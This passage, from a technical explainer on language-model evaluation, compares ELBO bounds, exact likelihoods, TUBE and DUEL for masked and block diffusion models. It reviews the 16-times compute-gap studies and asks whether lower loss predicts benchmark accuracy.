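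The bound applies only to the generation method it assumes. LLaDA and similar models normally fill in the positions where the network is most confident, not random ones. Changing the rule for choosing positions changes the probabilities the same network gives to texts, so it is effectively a different model. *Training and Inference on Any-Order Autoregressive Models the Right Way* (2022) explains that if the rule is deterministic, only one order can produce a given text, so the bound equals the likelihood. Turok and colleagues use this to calculate exact likelihoods.

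### Averaging several orders

Evaluators who want the likelihood under random orders can tighten the bound by drawing *K* orders, averaging the probabilities they give to the text, and only then taking the logarithm:

$$-\log p(x)\;\le\;-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}p(x\mid\sigma_k)\right]$$

With *K* = 1 this is the ordinary ELBO. The bound never gets looser as *K* grows, and it approaches the true log loss. For "rain today", the figures are:

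| Orders drawn | Perplexity bound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.24 |
| 2 | 2.11 |
| 4 | 2.05 |
| 16 | 2.01 |
| Exact value | 2.00 |

The second row shows why the bound is still too high. With two draws, a quarter of runs pick left to right both times, a quarter pick right to left both times, and half pick one of each. The average probabilities in these cases are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.25, and their mean across all runs is 0.25, the true value. But the log losses are 1.32, 3.32 and 2 bits, with a mean of 2.16. Underestimating the probability by 0.15 adds 1.32 bits, while overestimating it by the same amount subtracts only 0.68. The logarithm therefore turns an unbiased estimate of the probability into a biased estimate of the log loss. The estimated loss is too high on average, so it remains a valid upper bound in expectation, but a single run can be too low, as in the quarter of runs that give 1.32 bits instead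 of the true 2.

For other hidden variables, the evaluator averages the ratios *p*(*x*, *z*)/*r*(*z*|*x*). This is importance sampling, the method Chirkova and colleagues used for alternative tokenizations, so the resulting bounds are also called importance-weighted bounds. The evaluator has to average over probabilities of the whole text. Averaging each token's probability over the two orders first would give 0.65 for "rain" and 0.35 for "today", and their product is 0.23 instead of the correct 0.25.

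The main obstacle is the amount of computation. An ordinary masked diffusion model needs one pass through the network per token for each order, so scoring a 1,024-token text under 1,000 orders takes about a million passes. Sahoo and colleagues designed their Esoteric models to score a complete order in one pass. Models that write in a few large steps also need fewer passes. *Train the Sampler You Run* (2026) uses plans that fill in a block in two or four steps. All plans share the first pass, when everything is masked, so eight four-step plans would take 25 passes instead of 32.

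Long texts also need many more samples. In the experiment on one web text, the standard deviation between orders was 0.03 nats per token, or about 31 nats over 1,024 tokens. An order one standard deviation better than another therefore gives the text a probability roughly 20 trillion times as high. A few exceptionally good orders can account for most of the true average, and a sample of 1,000 may contain none of them. The results that Sahoo and colleagues label "exact", which use 1,000 or 5,000 orders, are still estimates of upper bounds. The remaining slack can also differ between two models evaluated with the same *K*.

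With continuous models, the evaluator often has to estimate the ratios too, and errors in those estimates can bias the multi-sample bound. Suppose a model's bound has no slack, but each estimated log ratio is too high or too low by 1 nat with equal probability. The errors average out in the ordinary ELBO. In the multi-sample version, they multiply each ratio by *e* or 1/*e*. These factors average 1.54, so with many samples the estimated log loss ends up 0.43 nats too low. Jiang and colleagues derive the same effect for normally distributed errors. Adding samples lowers the estimate, as it would with a tightening bound, but here the estimate falls below the true loss, so it can no longer be used to prove that the model beats a rival.

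## How loose the bounds are in practice

To find the slack in a published ELBO, researchers have to compute the exact likelihood or bound it from the other side. Two methods from 2026 do this for masked diffusion models, but they measure different things, because one network can have three different perplexities on the same text:

- the perplexity bound from the ELBO, which assumes random order
- the exact perplexity under random order, which is the quantity that the ELBO bounds
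- the exact perplexity under the deterministic order that the model uses in practice, which usually starts with the position where the network is most confident

The "rain today" example shows how they can differ. Suppose that when both positions are masked, the network's best guess for the first is "rain", with probability 0.8, and its best guess for the second is "again", with probability 0.3. The confidence rule fills the first position first, so the probability of "rain today" is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

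For the text "snow today", suppose the network gives "snow" 0.05 and then "today" 0.5 in this order, and "today" 0.2 and then "snow" 0.3 in the reverse order. The rule still starts with the first position because it depends on the network's best guess, not the actual word. The probability is therefore 0.025, although the reverse order would give 0.06.

| Text | ELBO, random order | Exact, random order | Exact, confidence order |
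|---|---|---|---|
| rain today | 2.24 | 2.00 | 1.58 |
| snow today | 5.08 | 4.85 | 6.32 |

The perplexity computed from the ELBO is higher than the exact random-order perplexity in both rows, as an upper bound must be. The confidence-order perplexity can be lower or higher than either, because it is computed under a different distribution over texts.

### Bounding the likelihood from the other side

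A better formula for the ELBO seems to tighten it only a little. *Efficient Perplexity Bound and Ratio Matching in Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (Haxholli, Gurbuz and colleagues, 2025) combines a bound on the KL divergence between data and model with an exact expression for the entropy of the data. This cancels a term that takes a lot of computation. The new bound was also lower in all 25 of the paper's comparisons, although its theorem does not guarantee this. For SEDD, an early discrete diffusion model, the perplexity bound on passages from novels fell from 52.18 to 51.78. The reductions ranged from 0.3% to 1.4%, but they don't measure how far the new bound is above the model's true perplexity.

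Ivanov and colleagues approach the likelihood from above. Their method, TUBE (Tangent Upper Bound on Evidence), uses the fact that a tangent to the graph of the logarithm never passes below it. Let ψ(*x*) be any positive guess at the probability of the text, which the paper calls a surrogate. The tangent at that point gives

$$\log p(x)\;\le\;\log\psi(x)+\frac{p(x)-\psi(x)}{\psi(x)}$$

with equality when the guess is exactly right. An upper bound on the log-likelihood is a lower bound on perplexity, so TUBE and the ELBO together bracket the true value.

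The right-hand side still contains *p*(*x*), which would take too much computation to calculate, but it is no longer inside a logarithm. An evaluator can therefore replace it with an average over a few random orders without introducing a bias. Suppose the guess for "rain today" is 0.2. The text has a probability of 0.4 from left to right, for which the formula gives −0.61 nats, and 0.1 in the reverse order, for which it gives −2.11. The mean is −1.36, the same value the formula gives for the true probability of 0.25. This is a valid upper bound, since the true log-likelihood is −1.39. The perplexity is therefore at least 1.97 by this bound and at most 2.24 by the ELBO.

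The upper and lower bounds are close together only if the guess is good. For the guess, Ivanov and colleagues tried an autoregressive model trained on the same data, but they got tighter bounds by averaging the diffusion model's own probabilities over a second, independent set of orders. Fine-tuning the autoregressive model on text from the diffusion model barely helped.

Some older methods also aim to bound the likelihood from above, but they apply a nonlinear step, such as a logarithm or a division, to sample averages, which can break the bound. Ivanov and colleagues found that two of these methods gave lower bounds of 18.55 and 18.76 on a model's perplexity, both above its exact perplexity of 18.46.

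### How much slack the block models have

That exact figure comes from a block diffusion model by Arriola and colleagues that writes in blocks of four tokens. Four positions have only 24 possible orders, so Ivanov and colleagues could run all of them for every block. For larger blocks they sampled 64 or 128 orders and computed the multi-sample bound. They tested models on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and on the news sentences of LM1B:

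| Text and block size | Autoregressive, exact | TUBE, lower bound | Many orders | ELBO, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText, 4 | 17.54 | 17.74 | 18.46 (exact) | 21.36 |
| OpenWebText, 8 | 17.54 | 18.67 | at most 19.24 | 22.18 |
| OpenWebText, 16 | 17.54 | 18.47 | at most 19.30 | 22.81 |
| LM1B, 4 | 22.46 | 25.63 | 26.45 (exact) | 28.95 |
| LM1B, 8 | 22.46 | 26.15 | at most 26.82 | 30.32 |
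| LM1B, 16 | 22.46 | 25.82 | at most 26.78 | 31.03 |

In the first row, the diffusion model is 3.82 points behind the autoregressive one when measured by the ELBO, but the true gap is 0.92. Slack in the bound, 0.146 nats per token, accounts for about three quarters of the apparent gap. On LM1B, the slack for the same block size was 0.090 nats and accounted for 39% of the gap, so slack measured on one dataset can't be used to correct results on another.

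The autoregressive model still has the lowest perplexity in every row. Its exact perplexity is below even the lower bounds on the diffusion models' perplexities, which the ELBO alone could not have shown.

The brackets are less conclusive for comparisons among the diffusion models. On LM1B, the ELBO gives a perplexity bound 1.37 points lower for blocks of four than for blocks of eight. The exact perplexity is 26.45 for blocks of four and somewhere between 26.15 and 26.82 for blocks of eight, so either could be better. On OpenWebText, blocks of four are better than blocks of eight, but the order of eight and 16 is uncertain.

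All of these figures are for a model that fills in one token at a time. Filling in all four positions at once raises the perplexity on OpenWebText from 18.46 to 97.78, because the model then predicts each token without using the other three. With two steps per block, the perplexity is between 21.55 and 27.40.

TUBE's bound can be very loose for long texts that are not divided into blocks. Suppose the guess ψ is too low by 0.01 nats per token. For a block of four tokens, the total error is 0.04 nats and the bound is loose by less than 0.001 nats. For a text of 1,024 tokens, the total error is 10.24 nats, so the true probability is about 28,000 times the guess. Because TUBE divides by the guess, the bound is then loose by about 28,000 nats.

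A guess that is too high matters much less, but the evaluator still has to estimate *p*(*x*), and a sample may miss the few orders that account for most of *p*(*x*). Almost every run would then give a bound that is too low, even though the average over infinitely many runs would be right. Ivanov and colleagues expect full-length models to be difficult for this reason, and they tested only block models.

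### Scoring the order a model uses

Turok and colleagues avoid the sum over orders by scoring the model under a deterministic rule. Their method, DUEL, replays the generation of a known text:

1. Mask every position and run the network.
2. Use the rule to choose the next position from the network's predictions.
3. Find the probability that the network gave to the true token at that position, and add its log loss to the total.
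4. Put the true token in place and run the network again, until no masks remain.

The result is exact because the rule allows only one order for each text. If two positions tie, the rule takes the leftmost. If it fills in several positions in one step, the evaluator adds their losses. The method does not cover models that choose positions at random or go back to change tokens.

The rule for choosing which position to fill next may use only the tokens already in place. Choosing the position where the true token has the highest probability would give better scores, but a model could not do this when generating text, because there is no true token yet. The probabilities of all possible texts would also add up to more than 1.

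Turok and colleagues applied DUEL with the confidence rule, one token at a time, to models of 110 million parameters with the same training data and compute:

| Model | OpenWebText, ELBO | OpenWebText, DUEL | LM1B, ELBO | LM1B, DUEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEDD | 24.10 | 22.58 | 32.68 | 31.51 |
| MDLM | 22.98 | 21.86 | 31.78 | 29.03 |
| Block diffusion, 16 | 22.27 | 20.76 | 30.60 | 28.39 |
| Block diffusion, 8 | 21.68 | 20.37 | 29.83 | 27.85 |
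| Block diffusion, 4 | 20.73 | 19.73 | 28.23 | 26.97 |

The autoregressive baselines had exact perplexities of 17.54 and 22.83. Switching from the ELBO to DUEL closes between 12% and 32% of the gap to these baselines, but the autoregressive model still has the lower perplexity in every case. SEDD and MDLM were trained to fill in whole sequences, but Turok and colleagues scored them in blocks of four, from left to right. The DUEL figures for SEDD and MDLM therefore describe those networks with an added generation rule.

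The autoregressive lead did not hold on all unfamiliar text. Turok and colleagues also took models trained on OpenWebText and tested them on seven other collections. The autoregressive model was ahead on four of them, including Wikipedia articles and news. All three diffusion models were ahead on the other three, which were passages from novels and two sets of scientific papers. On medical papers, for example, the autoregressive model had a perplexity of 48.59 and SEDD had 39.31. The ELBO was enough to prove that SEDD was ahead there, since it showed that SEDD's perplexity was at most 45.93.

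DUEL gave a lower figure than the ELBO in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and collection. The exception was MDLM on the passages from novels, where DUEL gave 48.42 and the ELBO gave 48.29. DUEL's figure can be higher because, as in the "snow today" example, the two figures refer to different distributions.

DUEL's exact scores take more computation than ELBO estimates on long texts, because DUEL needs about one pass through the network per token, while an ELBO estimate can use a single pass. On texts of 1,024 tokens, DUEL took 1,328 times as long as the ELBO estimate for MDLM and 56 to 60 times as long for the block models, which can reuse work from earlier blocks.

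### Why DUEL does not measure slack

For the block model with four-token blocks, Turok and colleagues report perplexities on OpenWebText of 20.73 from the ELBO and 19.73 from DUEL. Ivanov and colleagues report an exact 18.46 for the same public model under random order. The model therefore predicts text worse in the order it would use in practice than in random order.

| Change in what is scored | Perplexity | Difference in nats per token |
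|---|---|---|
| From the ELBO to exact random order | 20.73 to 18.46 | −0.116 |
| From exact random order to confidence order | 18.46 to 19.73 | +0.067 |
| From the ELBO to confidence order | 20.73 to 19.73 | −0.049 |

In this case, the drop from the ELBO to DUEL is less than half the slack, because the change of order cancels the rest. In another model, the change of order could instead add to the drop.

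The two studies used different samples of the test set, and Ivanov and colleagues' ELBO estimate is 21.36 instead of 20.73, but the samples probably do not explain why confidence order did worse. When the model fills in all four positions at once, there is only one order, so both studies score the same distribution. Ivanov and colleagues report 97.78, while Turok and colleagues report 106.10 on a harder subset, where the one-token DUEL figure is 21.09 instead of 19.73. Scaling 106.10 down in proportion gives about 99, so the samples seem to differ by only one or two percent, too little to account for the 7% gap between 18.46 and 19.73.

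Random order can do better than confidence order because its likelihood averages the probabilities from all 24 orders. If one order gives a block a very low probability, another may still give it a high one. The ELBO lacks this benefit because it averages the log losses. Confidence order does better than the typical single order (a drop from 20.73 to 19.73), but not better than the averaged probabilities of all 24.

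The perplexity also depends on the choice of deterministic rule. On 1,000 texts, the model with 16-token blocks had a perplexity of 22.04 with the confidence rule and 21.46 when it wrote from left to right. Part of the improvement from DUEL therefore depends on which rule the evaluator chooses. Turok and colleagues describe the improvement as coming entirely from evaluation, which is true in the sense that the network does not change. DUEL with a particular rule is appropriate for someone who plans to run the model with that rule, but measuring how much a published ELBO overstated the loss requires the exact random-order likelihood, or upper and lower bounds on it.

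### The 16-times compute gap

Shen Nie and colleagues published the best-known comparison between the two kinds of model in *Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text* (2025). They concluded that a masked diffusion model needs about 16 times as much training compute as an autoregressive model to reach the same loss. They used exact losses for the autoregressive models and the ELBO for the diffusion models.

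Turok and colleagues repeated the analysis with the released models, which have between 19 million and about a billion parameters. The models came from five training budgets, the largest of which was 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. For each budget, Turok and colleagues fitted a curve to find the lowest loss that any model size could reach. They then fitted a power law, in which the lowest loss is proportional to the compute raised to the power −*a*. The extra compute that diffusion needs is

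$$\text{multiple}=\left(\frac{\text{loss}_{\text{diffusion}}}{\text{loss}_{\text{autoregressive}}}\right)^{1/a}$$

At the largest budget, the autoregressive loss was 2.436 nats per token. The diffusion loss was 2.897 measured with the ELBO and 2.825 with DUEL, and the multiple fell from 15.9 to 9.4.

A 2.5% reduction in loss has such a large effect because *a* is only about 0.063, so the formula raises the ratio of the losses to roughly the 16th power. Small errors grow in the same way. The fitted *a* was 0.0626 for the ELBO and 0.0661 for DUEL. If *a* had stayed at 0.0626, the lower loss would have reduced the multiple to 10.7 instead of 9.4.

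For this test, Turok and colleagues had the diffusion models generate text from left to right, to match the autoregressive models. The multiple of 9.4 therefore does not apply to diffusion models that use the confidence rule, as LLaDA does.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, did use the confidence rule. They trained about 1,700 models of ten designs and scored them all on the same 49,152 sequences. For ordinary masked diffusion models, switching from the ELBO to DUEL lowered the multiple from 17.8 to 12.8.

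Part of the difference between the studies comes from how they read the multiple off the fitted curves. Turok and colleagues followed Nie and colleagues and extended the diffusion curve until it reached the autoregressive loss, which happens well beyond the largest budget used for the fits. Wang and colleagues instead looked up how little compute an autoregressive model needs to match the diffusion loss, which stays within the measured range. They report their results both ways. The second row below applies their method to Turok and colleagues' fitted values:

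| Study and method | Multiple from the ELBO | Multiple from DUEL |
|---|---|---|
| Turok and colleagues, diffusion curve extended | 15.9 | 9.4 |
| Turok and colleagues, autoregressive curve | 14.7 | 9.9 |
| Wang and colleagues, diffusion curve extended | 16.5 | 10.5 |
| Wang and colleagues, autoregressive curve | 17.8 | 12.8 |

Decoding order probably explains some of the remaining difference. Left-to-right order had the lower perplexity in Turok and colleagues' block model and may also have given them a lower multiple here. Consistent with this, DUEL lowered the loss at the largest budget by 0.072 nats in their study, but by only about 0.05 nats according to Wang and colleagues' fitted curves.

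The studies also count compute differently. The older count, six operations per parameter for each training token, leaves out part of the work of attention, the step in which the network compares positions with each other. The omission is larger for masked diffusion because each position attends to the whole sequence, while a position in an autoregressive model attends only to what comes before it. In a model of 472 million parameters, the omitted work is 15.5% of training compute for masked diffusion and 8.4% for an autoregressive model. Wang and colleagues include it, which tends to raise the diffusion multiple. They also trained their own models with a less noisy version of the loss, so the two studies scored different networks.

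These differences make it unwise to quote 9 or 13 as the true multiple. In both studies, scoring with the ELBO raised diffusion's apparent compute requirement by roughly 40% to 70% over scoring under a fixed rule, and ordinary masked diffusion still needed around ten times the compute. Neither result separates slack in the bound from the effect of the order.

### When the bound hides a better design

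Wang and colleagues scored every diffusion design both ways, so their results also show how the ELBO affects comparisons between diffusion models. Besides ordinary masked diffusion, they trained block models with one network and block models with two parts, an encoder that reads the finished text and a decoder that fills in the current block. These are the compute multiples for some of the designs:

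| Design | Multiple from the ELBO | Multiple from DUEL |
|---|---|---|
| Masked diffusion, whole sequence | 17.8 | 12.8 |
| Block diffusion, 32 tokens | 16.5 | 9.6 |
| Block diffusion, 8 tokens | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| Encoder and decoder, 32 tokens | 12.0 | 7.8 |
| Encoder and decoder, 16 tokens | 9.8 | 6.3 |
| Encoder and decoder, 4 tokens | 4.2 | 3.0 |

Moving from whole sequences to blocks of 32 saves 7% of the compute as measured by the ELBO and 25% as measured by DUEL. A developer who relied on the ELBO might reasonably have decided that blocks of this size were not worth the effort.

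The encoder-decoder design with 16-token blocks scores better than plain block diffusion with 8-token blocks under the ELBO, but worse under DUEL. A choice between two diffusion models can therefore depend on how the evaluator scores them. This reversal does not establish which design is better, because both differences are small and Wang and colleagues used a single random seed.

Autoregressive models needed the least compute throughout, though the best diffusion design needed less than three times as much. At a budget three times the largest used for the fits, the autoregressive model was still ahead of the encoder-decoder design with 16-token blocks by 0.26 nats per token, almost exactly as the fitted curves predicted.

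### Choosing answers by likelihood

Using the ELBO instead of the exact likelihood can also change a model's results on multiple-choice tests. The evaluator scores each possible answer and picks the one with the highest score. The two scores can lead to different picks only if the slack varies between answers to the same question.

Turok and colleagues tested LLaDA, with 8 billion parameters, on six sets of questions. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

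| Test | ELBO | DUEL, confidence order | DUEL, left to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuTual (dialogue) | 50.1 | 51.6 | 51.7 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 34.1 | 39.0 | 41.6 |
| LSAT reading comprehension | 55.4 | 60.2 | 65.1 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 74.8 | 76.1 | 76.7 |
| LSAT logical reasoning | 41.0 | 42.5 | 45.0 |
| HellaSwag (finishing a passage) | 70.7 | 71.4 | 71.1 |
| Average | 54.3 | 56.8 | 58.5 |

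DUEL also needed fewer passes through the network here because the answers are short. It averaged 18 to 29 passes per answer, compared with 128 random maskings for the ELBO.

Some of the ELBO's disadvantage is probably sampling noise. On LSAT reading comprehension, its accuracy was 43.9% with 32 maskings, 52.0% with 64 and 55.4% with 128, so it might have risen further with more maskings. Turok and colleagues also chose only tests with answers of about 18 tokens or more, which makes a difference between the two scores more likely to show. Very short answers have few orders to choose between, and the two scores nearly coincide.

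Wang and colleagues found smaller gains in their own models, which are much smaller than LLaDA. DUEL raised average accuracy across eight benchmarks by 0.4 percentage points for ordinary masked diffusion and by 0.8 to 1.1 points for the block designs.

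## Whether a lower loss means a better model

If two models' losses are exact and measured on the same text in the same unit, the model with the lower loss predicts that text better. People usually want something else from a model, such as readable writing or correct answers. A lower loss doesn't guarantee either, although in many experiments it is associated with better results.

### Good predictions and bad writing

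In *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) show that a model can have an excellent likelihood and still produce almost nothing but noise. They write about images and credit the argument to van den Oord and Dambre, but the same argument applies to text.

Take a good language model with distribution *p*, and a noise generator *q* that picks tokens at random. A mixture of the two makes one random choice before each document. It uses the good model 1% of the time and the noise generator the other 99%. Its probability for any document *x* is

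$$m(x)=0.01\,p(x)+0.99\,q(x)\;\ge\;0.01\,p(x)$$

and therefore

$$-\ln m(x)\;\le\;-\ln p(x)+\ln 100$$

The mixture's loss is at most 4.61 nats higher than the good model's, however long the document is. Over 1,024 tokens, that is 0.0045 nats per token, which raises a perplexity of 20 to 20.09. By comparison, the published bounds of MDLM and Duo on web pages differ by 0.075 nats per token, or about 76 nats over the same length. A change that ruins 99% of a model's output can therefore raise its loss by far too little to affect its rank. The effect is larger for short texts. In a 20-token post, the same 4.61 nats would raise the perplexity from 20 to about 25.

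Nearly all the extra loss falls on the first token. Suppose the noise generator picks uniformly from 50,000 tokens, and the good model gives each real token a probability of 1/20. The mixture's loss on the first token is then 4.57 nats higher than the good model's. That token was 2,500 times as likely under the good model as under the noise generator, so seeing it raises the weight on the good model from 1% to 96%. The extra loss is only 0.04 nats on the second token and almost zero on later ones.

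For the same reason, the mixture can work well when it has a prompt. Theis and colleagues make this point about filling in missing parts of an image, where the visible part already rules out the noise. After a few words of real text, the mixture continues almost exactly as the good model would. Someone who gives it a paragraph to continue may never notice that it produces noise 99 times out of 100 without a prompt.

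A model can also produce good text and have infinite perplexity. A program that stores human-written documents and prints one at random does this, because it gives any new document a probability of zero. If this program replaces the noise generator in the mixture, the loss again rises by at most 4.61 nats, but the model now prints human writing 99% of the time instead of gibberish. Two models can therefore have almost the same loss and differ greatly in the quality of the text they produce.

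Nobody would train such a mixture on purpose, so the argument shows only what is possible. Theis and colleagues mention an experiment in which image models with better likelihoods were also better at fooling human observers. They warn that the link might disappear among models with different training objectives, since all of those models had been trained to maximize likelihood.

### Diffusion families and a mathematics test

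In *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Sahoo and colleagues trained four designs with different objectives: an autoregressive model, the masked diffusion model MDLM, the uniform-state model Duo, and Eso-LM, a masked model that can reuse earlier computation while generating text. All four had the same training data, tokenizer and context length. They estimated each design's lowest validation loss at five compute budgets, using the same curve-fitting method as the studies of the 16-times compute gap.

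The autoregressive design had the lowest losses. MDLM needed about 14 times as much compute to match it, Duo 23 times and Eso-LM 32 times. These comparisons use likelihood bounds for the diffusion models.

The researchers then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model of each design on 2.1 trillion tokens. They trained each one further (fine-tuning) on 385,000 examples of school mathematics problems and tested it on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 such problems. Duo solved 65.8%, the autoregressive model 62.9%, MDLM 58.8% and Eso-LM 33.4%. Duo came first despite having a worse validation perplexity than the autoregressive model and MDLM.

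Part of Duo's lead depends on the fine-tuning settings. The learning rate starts high and falls during training, and Sahoo and colleagues tried six combinations of highest and lowest rates for three of the designs. These are the percentages solved after five passes through the training problems:

| Highest and lowest learning rate (millionths) | Autoregressive | MDLM | Duo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 2 | 62.9 | 58.4 | 64.6 |
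| 20 and 0.05 | 59.0 | 56.6 | 66.0 |
| 20 and 0.5 | 61.6 | 58.8 | 65.8 |
| 20 and 2 | 59.1 | 61.7 | 65.0 |
| 40 and 2 | 55.0 | 57.9 | 62.9 |
| 50 and 5 | 50.7 | 55.3 | 60.5 |

MDLM's best result is 61.7%, up from 58.8% in the main comparison, which reduces Duo's lead over it from 7.0 points to 4.3. Eso-LM was tested with only one combination of settings, so its low score may partly reflect a poor choice. Duo's best result is 3.1 points above the autoregressive model's. With 1,319 problems, the standard error of this difference is about 1.9 points if the two models' errors are independent, so the lead could be partly luck. But Duo was ahead in all six rows, so a lucky learning rate is unlikely to explain its lead.

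The experiment shows that published perplexities can be a poor guide to mathematics scores across diffusion families, but it does not prove that a model with a higher loss did better. Duo's perplexity is only an upper bound, so its true perplexity could be lower than MDLM's or even the autoregressive model's. The bound also applies to Duo before fine-tuning, generating by its usual diffusion process, whereas in the test every model generated its answers from left to right, one token at a time.

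The winner changed on six sets of multiple-choice questions, where the autoregressive model came first every time and averaged 56.9% accuracy. Duo averaged 47.1%, MDLM 46.9% and Eso-LM 41.1%, while guessing would give about 35%. Differences in the bound's slack from one answer to another may have lowered the diffusion models' accuracy. Even so, MDLM was no more accurate than Duo overall, despite its better perplexity bound.

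Sahoo and colleagues also argue that a model with a worse perplexity can be preferable because it generates text faster. They measured how many tokens per second each design could produce at a given quality of text. The autoregressive model produced the best text and was the best choice below 200 tokens per second. Duo was best between 200 and 400 and above 600, while Eso-LM, which had the worst losses, was best between 400 and 600. They measured quality by generative perplexity, itself a flawed measure. Speed is a good reason to choose a model, but it is separate from how well the model predicts text. Speed also doesn't explain Duo's mathematics score, since all four models generated about 25 tokens per second in that test.

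### One network with 85 tokenizers

Even when autoregressive models have exact losses, their ranking by loss can differ from their ranking on tasks if their tokenizers differ. In the clearest case, Schaeffer and Koyejo scored uniform predictors, which have learned nothing, on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four answers labelled A to D. Every predictor chose the first label, because either the four labels tied or the first had the fewest tokens. Accuracy was therefore 22.95% at every vocabulary size, while the loss on the correct label ranged from 4.34 to 10 bits per byte.

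The trained models came from a collection that Clara Meister released in 2026. Meister trained a 24-layer network with each of 85 tokenizers, using the same documents in the same order. The number of parameters varied with vocabulary size, from 0.98 to 1.60 billion.

Schaeffer and Koyejo measured each model's bits per byte on the text of four benchmarks, including the correct answers, and compared it with the model's score on the same benchmark. A correlation of −1 would mean that scores rise in a straight line as the loss falls, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The last column shows the strongest correlation that random variation between repeated training runs would allow:

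| Benchmark | Task | Correlation | Limit set by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Recognizing the grammatical sentence in a pair | +0.02 | 0.90 |
| MBPP | Writing short programs | −0.22 | 0.51 |
| HumanEval | Completing program functions | −0.28 | 0.77 |
| GSM8K | Solving school mathematics problems | −0.30 | 0.66 |

The loss accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in scores even on GSM8K. Noise obscures part of the relationship, because scores varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much between tokenizers as between repeated runs. Dividing the GSM8K correlation by the limit set by this noise gives about −0.45, which would still be only a moderate correlation. Noise cannot be the whole explanation, because BLiMP had the least noise and the weakest correlation. Five other studies, including SuperBPE, trained models with several tokenizers and also found that bits per byte and task scores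 can rank models differently.

Tomasz Limisiewicz, who uses bits per byte in his research on tokenizers, replied that the loss should be measured on held-out training text, not on the benchmark. He argued that bits per byte on that text is "a good early signal" of performance. Schaeffer and Koyejo tested this and found a much stronger rank correlation with GSM8K scores, −0.65. Among pairs of tokenizers whose GSM8K scores differed by less than the typical variation between runs, the one with the lower loss had the higher score 61% of the time.

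They do not accept this as evidence that the loss measures mathematical skill, because the loss and the score come from different kinds of text. That objection matters less to a developer who only wants to predict which model will score higher. The result also depends on the choice of text, which is a more serious problem. When they measured the loss on multilingual text, models with higher losses tended to score better on BLiMP (+0.31) and MBPP (+0.36). Developers would need to choose the text before seeing the scores, or they could pick whichever text happened to agree with the scores.

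### Format, decision and rendering

Schaeffer and Koyejo explain the weak correlations by splitting the loss on a correct answer into three parts. Let *x* be the question, *y*\* the exact text of the reference answer and *c*\* the option it stands for. Let *F* mean that the model's response is one of the accepted options at all. By the chain rule,

$$-\log_2 p(y^*\mid x)=\underbrace{-\log_2 P(F\mid x)}_{\text{format}}\;\underbrace{-\log_2 P(c^*\mid F,x)}_{\text{decision}}\;\underbrace{-\log_2 P(y^*\mid c^*,F,x)}_{\text{rendering}}$$

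The format term is the part of the loss that depends on the probability of giving one of the options instead of something else. The decision term depends on the probability of choosing the correct option among them, and the rendering term depends on the probability of writing that option in exactly the words of the reference.

Suppose we ask two models whether the Moon is larger than the Earth. The reference answer is "No", and "no" is also acceptable. Model G gives "No" and "no" a probability of 0.15 each, "yes" 0.10, and all other responses 0.60. Model H gives "No" 0.32, "yes" 0.48, and other responses 0.20.

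| | Format (bits) | Decision (bits) | Rendering (bits) | Total loss (bits) | Option chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model G | 1.32 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 2.74 | No |
| Model H | 0.32 | 1.32 | 0.00 | 1.64 | Yes |

Model H has a much lower loss on the correct answer but chooses the wrong one. Its advantage comes entirely from the format and rendering terms, which don't affect a multiple-choice score because that score depends only on how the model divides its probability among the options.

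Rendering matters most when a task has many correct responses, as when many programs pass the same tests or many explanations lead to the same number. Changing the loss formula would not solve this. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no score can both ignore rendering and give its best value only to the true distribution of exact responses. This conflict is much like the tokenizer trilemma.

To see which part of the loss changes with the tokenizer, they tested 49 trained models from two collections on four multiple-choice benchmarks, scoring each model on both the letter and the full text of the answer. Each option had only one accepted wording, so the rendering term was zero. In all 16 combinations of collection, benchmark and scoring method, the format term accounted for more of the difference in loss between tokenizers than the decision term did. With full-text answers, an increase of 0.10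 bits per byte in the loss was associated with an increase of 0.003 to 0.046 in the decision term. The letter results are weaker evidence because every model performed at about chance level, which left the decision term little room to vary.

The decision term was also the better guide to accuracy on two of three benchmarks. These are rank correlations across 24 tokenizers with full-text answers:

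| Benchmark | Accuracy and total loss | Accuracy and decision term |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | −0.37 | −0.89 |
| HellaSwag (finishing a passage) | −0.81 | −0.94 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | −0.47 | −0.43 |

The total loss worked well on HellaSwag, probably because people wrote the correct endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones. Getting better at predicting human writing therefore raises the probability of the correct ending more than that of the wrong ones. So how closely loss and accuracy agree across tokenizers depends partly on where a test's wrong answers come from.

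### When loss does predict task scores

The link is much stronger when the models share a tokenizer and training data. In one of the earlier studies that Schaeffer and Koyejo review, Du and colleagues found that models with the same training recipe and loss reached the same task scores. Gadre and colleagues found that average error across many tasks falls predictably with validation loss. But a later reanalysis by Lourie and colleagues found predictable trends for fewer than half of individual tasks.

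In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) tested whether it matters how a model reached its loss. They trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on text from one collection. Some models saw each document once, while others saw it repeatedly or trained on paraphrases as well. When they plotted average accuracy on five benchmarks against validation bits per byte, all the runs fell on a single curve. Two models with the same loss therefore had about the same accuracy, even if one was larger or had trained on repeated text.

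Qin and colleagues conclude that validation loss is enough to predict performance, whatever the training settings. This is too strong for models with nearly equal losses. The runs cover a wide range of model sizes, which can hide disagreement between loss and task scores among models of one size, as it did with the unigram-normalized loss. The single curve is good evidence that a large improvement in loss brings better task scores, but it doesn't show that comparing losses can identify the better of two similar models.

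A lower loss can also indicate a better model across different training methods if the likelihoods are exact. Wang and colleagues compared autoregressive, masked diffusion and block diffusion models with the same data and tokenizer, using DUEL to score the diffusion models. They ranked five designs by loss and by average accuracy on eight benchmarks. The two rankings were identical at the three largest compute budgets and differed only within the noise at the two smallest.

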